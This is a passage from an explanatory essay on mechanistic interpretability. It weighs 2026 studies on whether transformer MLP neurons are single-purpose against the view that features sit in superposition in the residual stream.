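A clear failure would mean that the vector the model adds for A depends on whether B is present. The encoder could still be linear in a longer list of features, such as one that includes "the dog is ill" as well as the dog and the vet. Curved features and unexplained error can therefore show that a particular list of single directions is incomplete, but they can't show that the model compresses nonlinearly.

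### Are neurons already single-purpose?

Superposition became popular partly as an explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that such neurons are much rarer in transformers' MLP layers than the field had believed. An MLP layer reads the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to each of its neurons and adds the result back to the stream.

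*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the broadest claim. Its preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. About 90% of these units had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to the way a neuron's function grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

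Cammarata also disputes the early evidence from image classifiers. In a well-known circuit in InceptionV1, the network seemed to store a car feature across neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who helped to find that circuit, now says that no later neuron uses the combination. In versions retrained across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than for mixtures of unrelated ones. The toy models can merge features in a similar way, storing only the sum of two correlated features when they are short of dimensions. But the superposition hypothesis was new in claiming that networks pack unrelated features into one neuron, and Cammarata's observation is evidence against that claim.

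The essay presents its account as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests more specific claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, the experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of neurons, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages in which a neuron fired. But Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

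The sparsity figure does not hold for ordinary models. The pseudonymous *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% of the expert neurons in the Goodfire test. The share fell with size in all four families of ordinary models. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so an explanation of one prediction could become longer as models grow.

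A neuron can also look polysemantic because researchers examine only what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the Gospel of John. The prompts are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

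*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. A neuron that represented both cats and cars would therefore add the same mixture of the two, up to sign and scale, whichever made it fire. Finding few such mixtures is evidence against features sharing neurons. The evidence from facts was less clear, because a model usually got a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons, although those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

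In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE learns. Together, these results weaken the argument that polysemantic neurons are evidence of superposition. That argument was already weak because a rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic.

### Why the residual stream can still be in superposition

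MLP activations have preferred axes because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has essentially no preferred axes, because we could rotate it and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's output. Its individual coordinates therefore needn't mean anything, and findings about neurons don't transfer to them.

Overlap in the residual stream is hard to avoid even if every neuron has a single purpose. Pythia-410M has 24 MLP layers with 4,096 neurons each, and all 98,304 neurons write to a stream with 1,024 dimensions. At most 1,024 of their output vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so vectors with different meanings must overlap unless most neurons write along the same few directions. Later layers can still read these vectors if few are active at once and the overlaps are small.

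In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes this combined view and expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream has more need for compression. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and the error correction required would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites a method that decomposes a model's weights into components and found fewer active MLP components than neurons. These are reasons to expect such a division, but they don't measure it, and they apply to models that use nearly all of their capacity.

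If we take an MLP layer's neuron activations as the features, the layer compresses them into the residual stream linearly, because each neuron adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation. The nonlinearity comes earlier, when the layer computes those activations. The architecture guarantees this linear compression whatever the model has learned, but only for this choice of features. If a fact depends on many neurons, the pattern across them could change with the context, and the fact would then have no fixed direction in the stream, even though each neuron writes in one.
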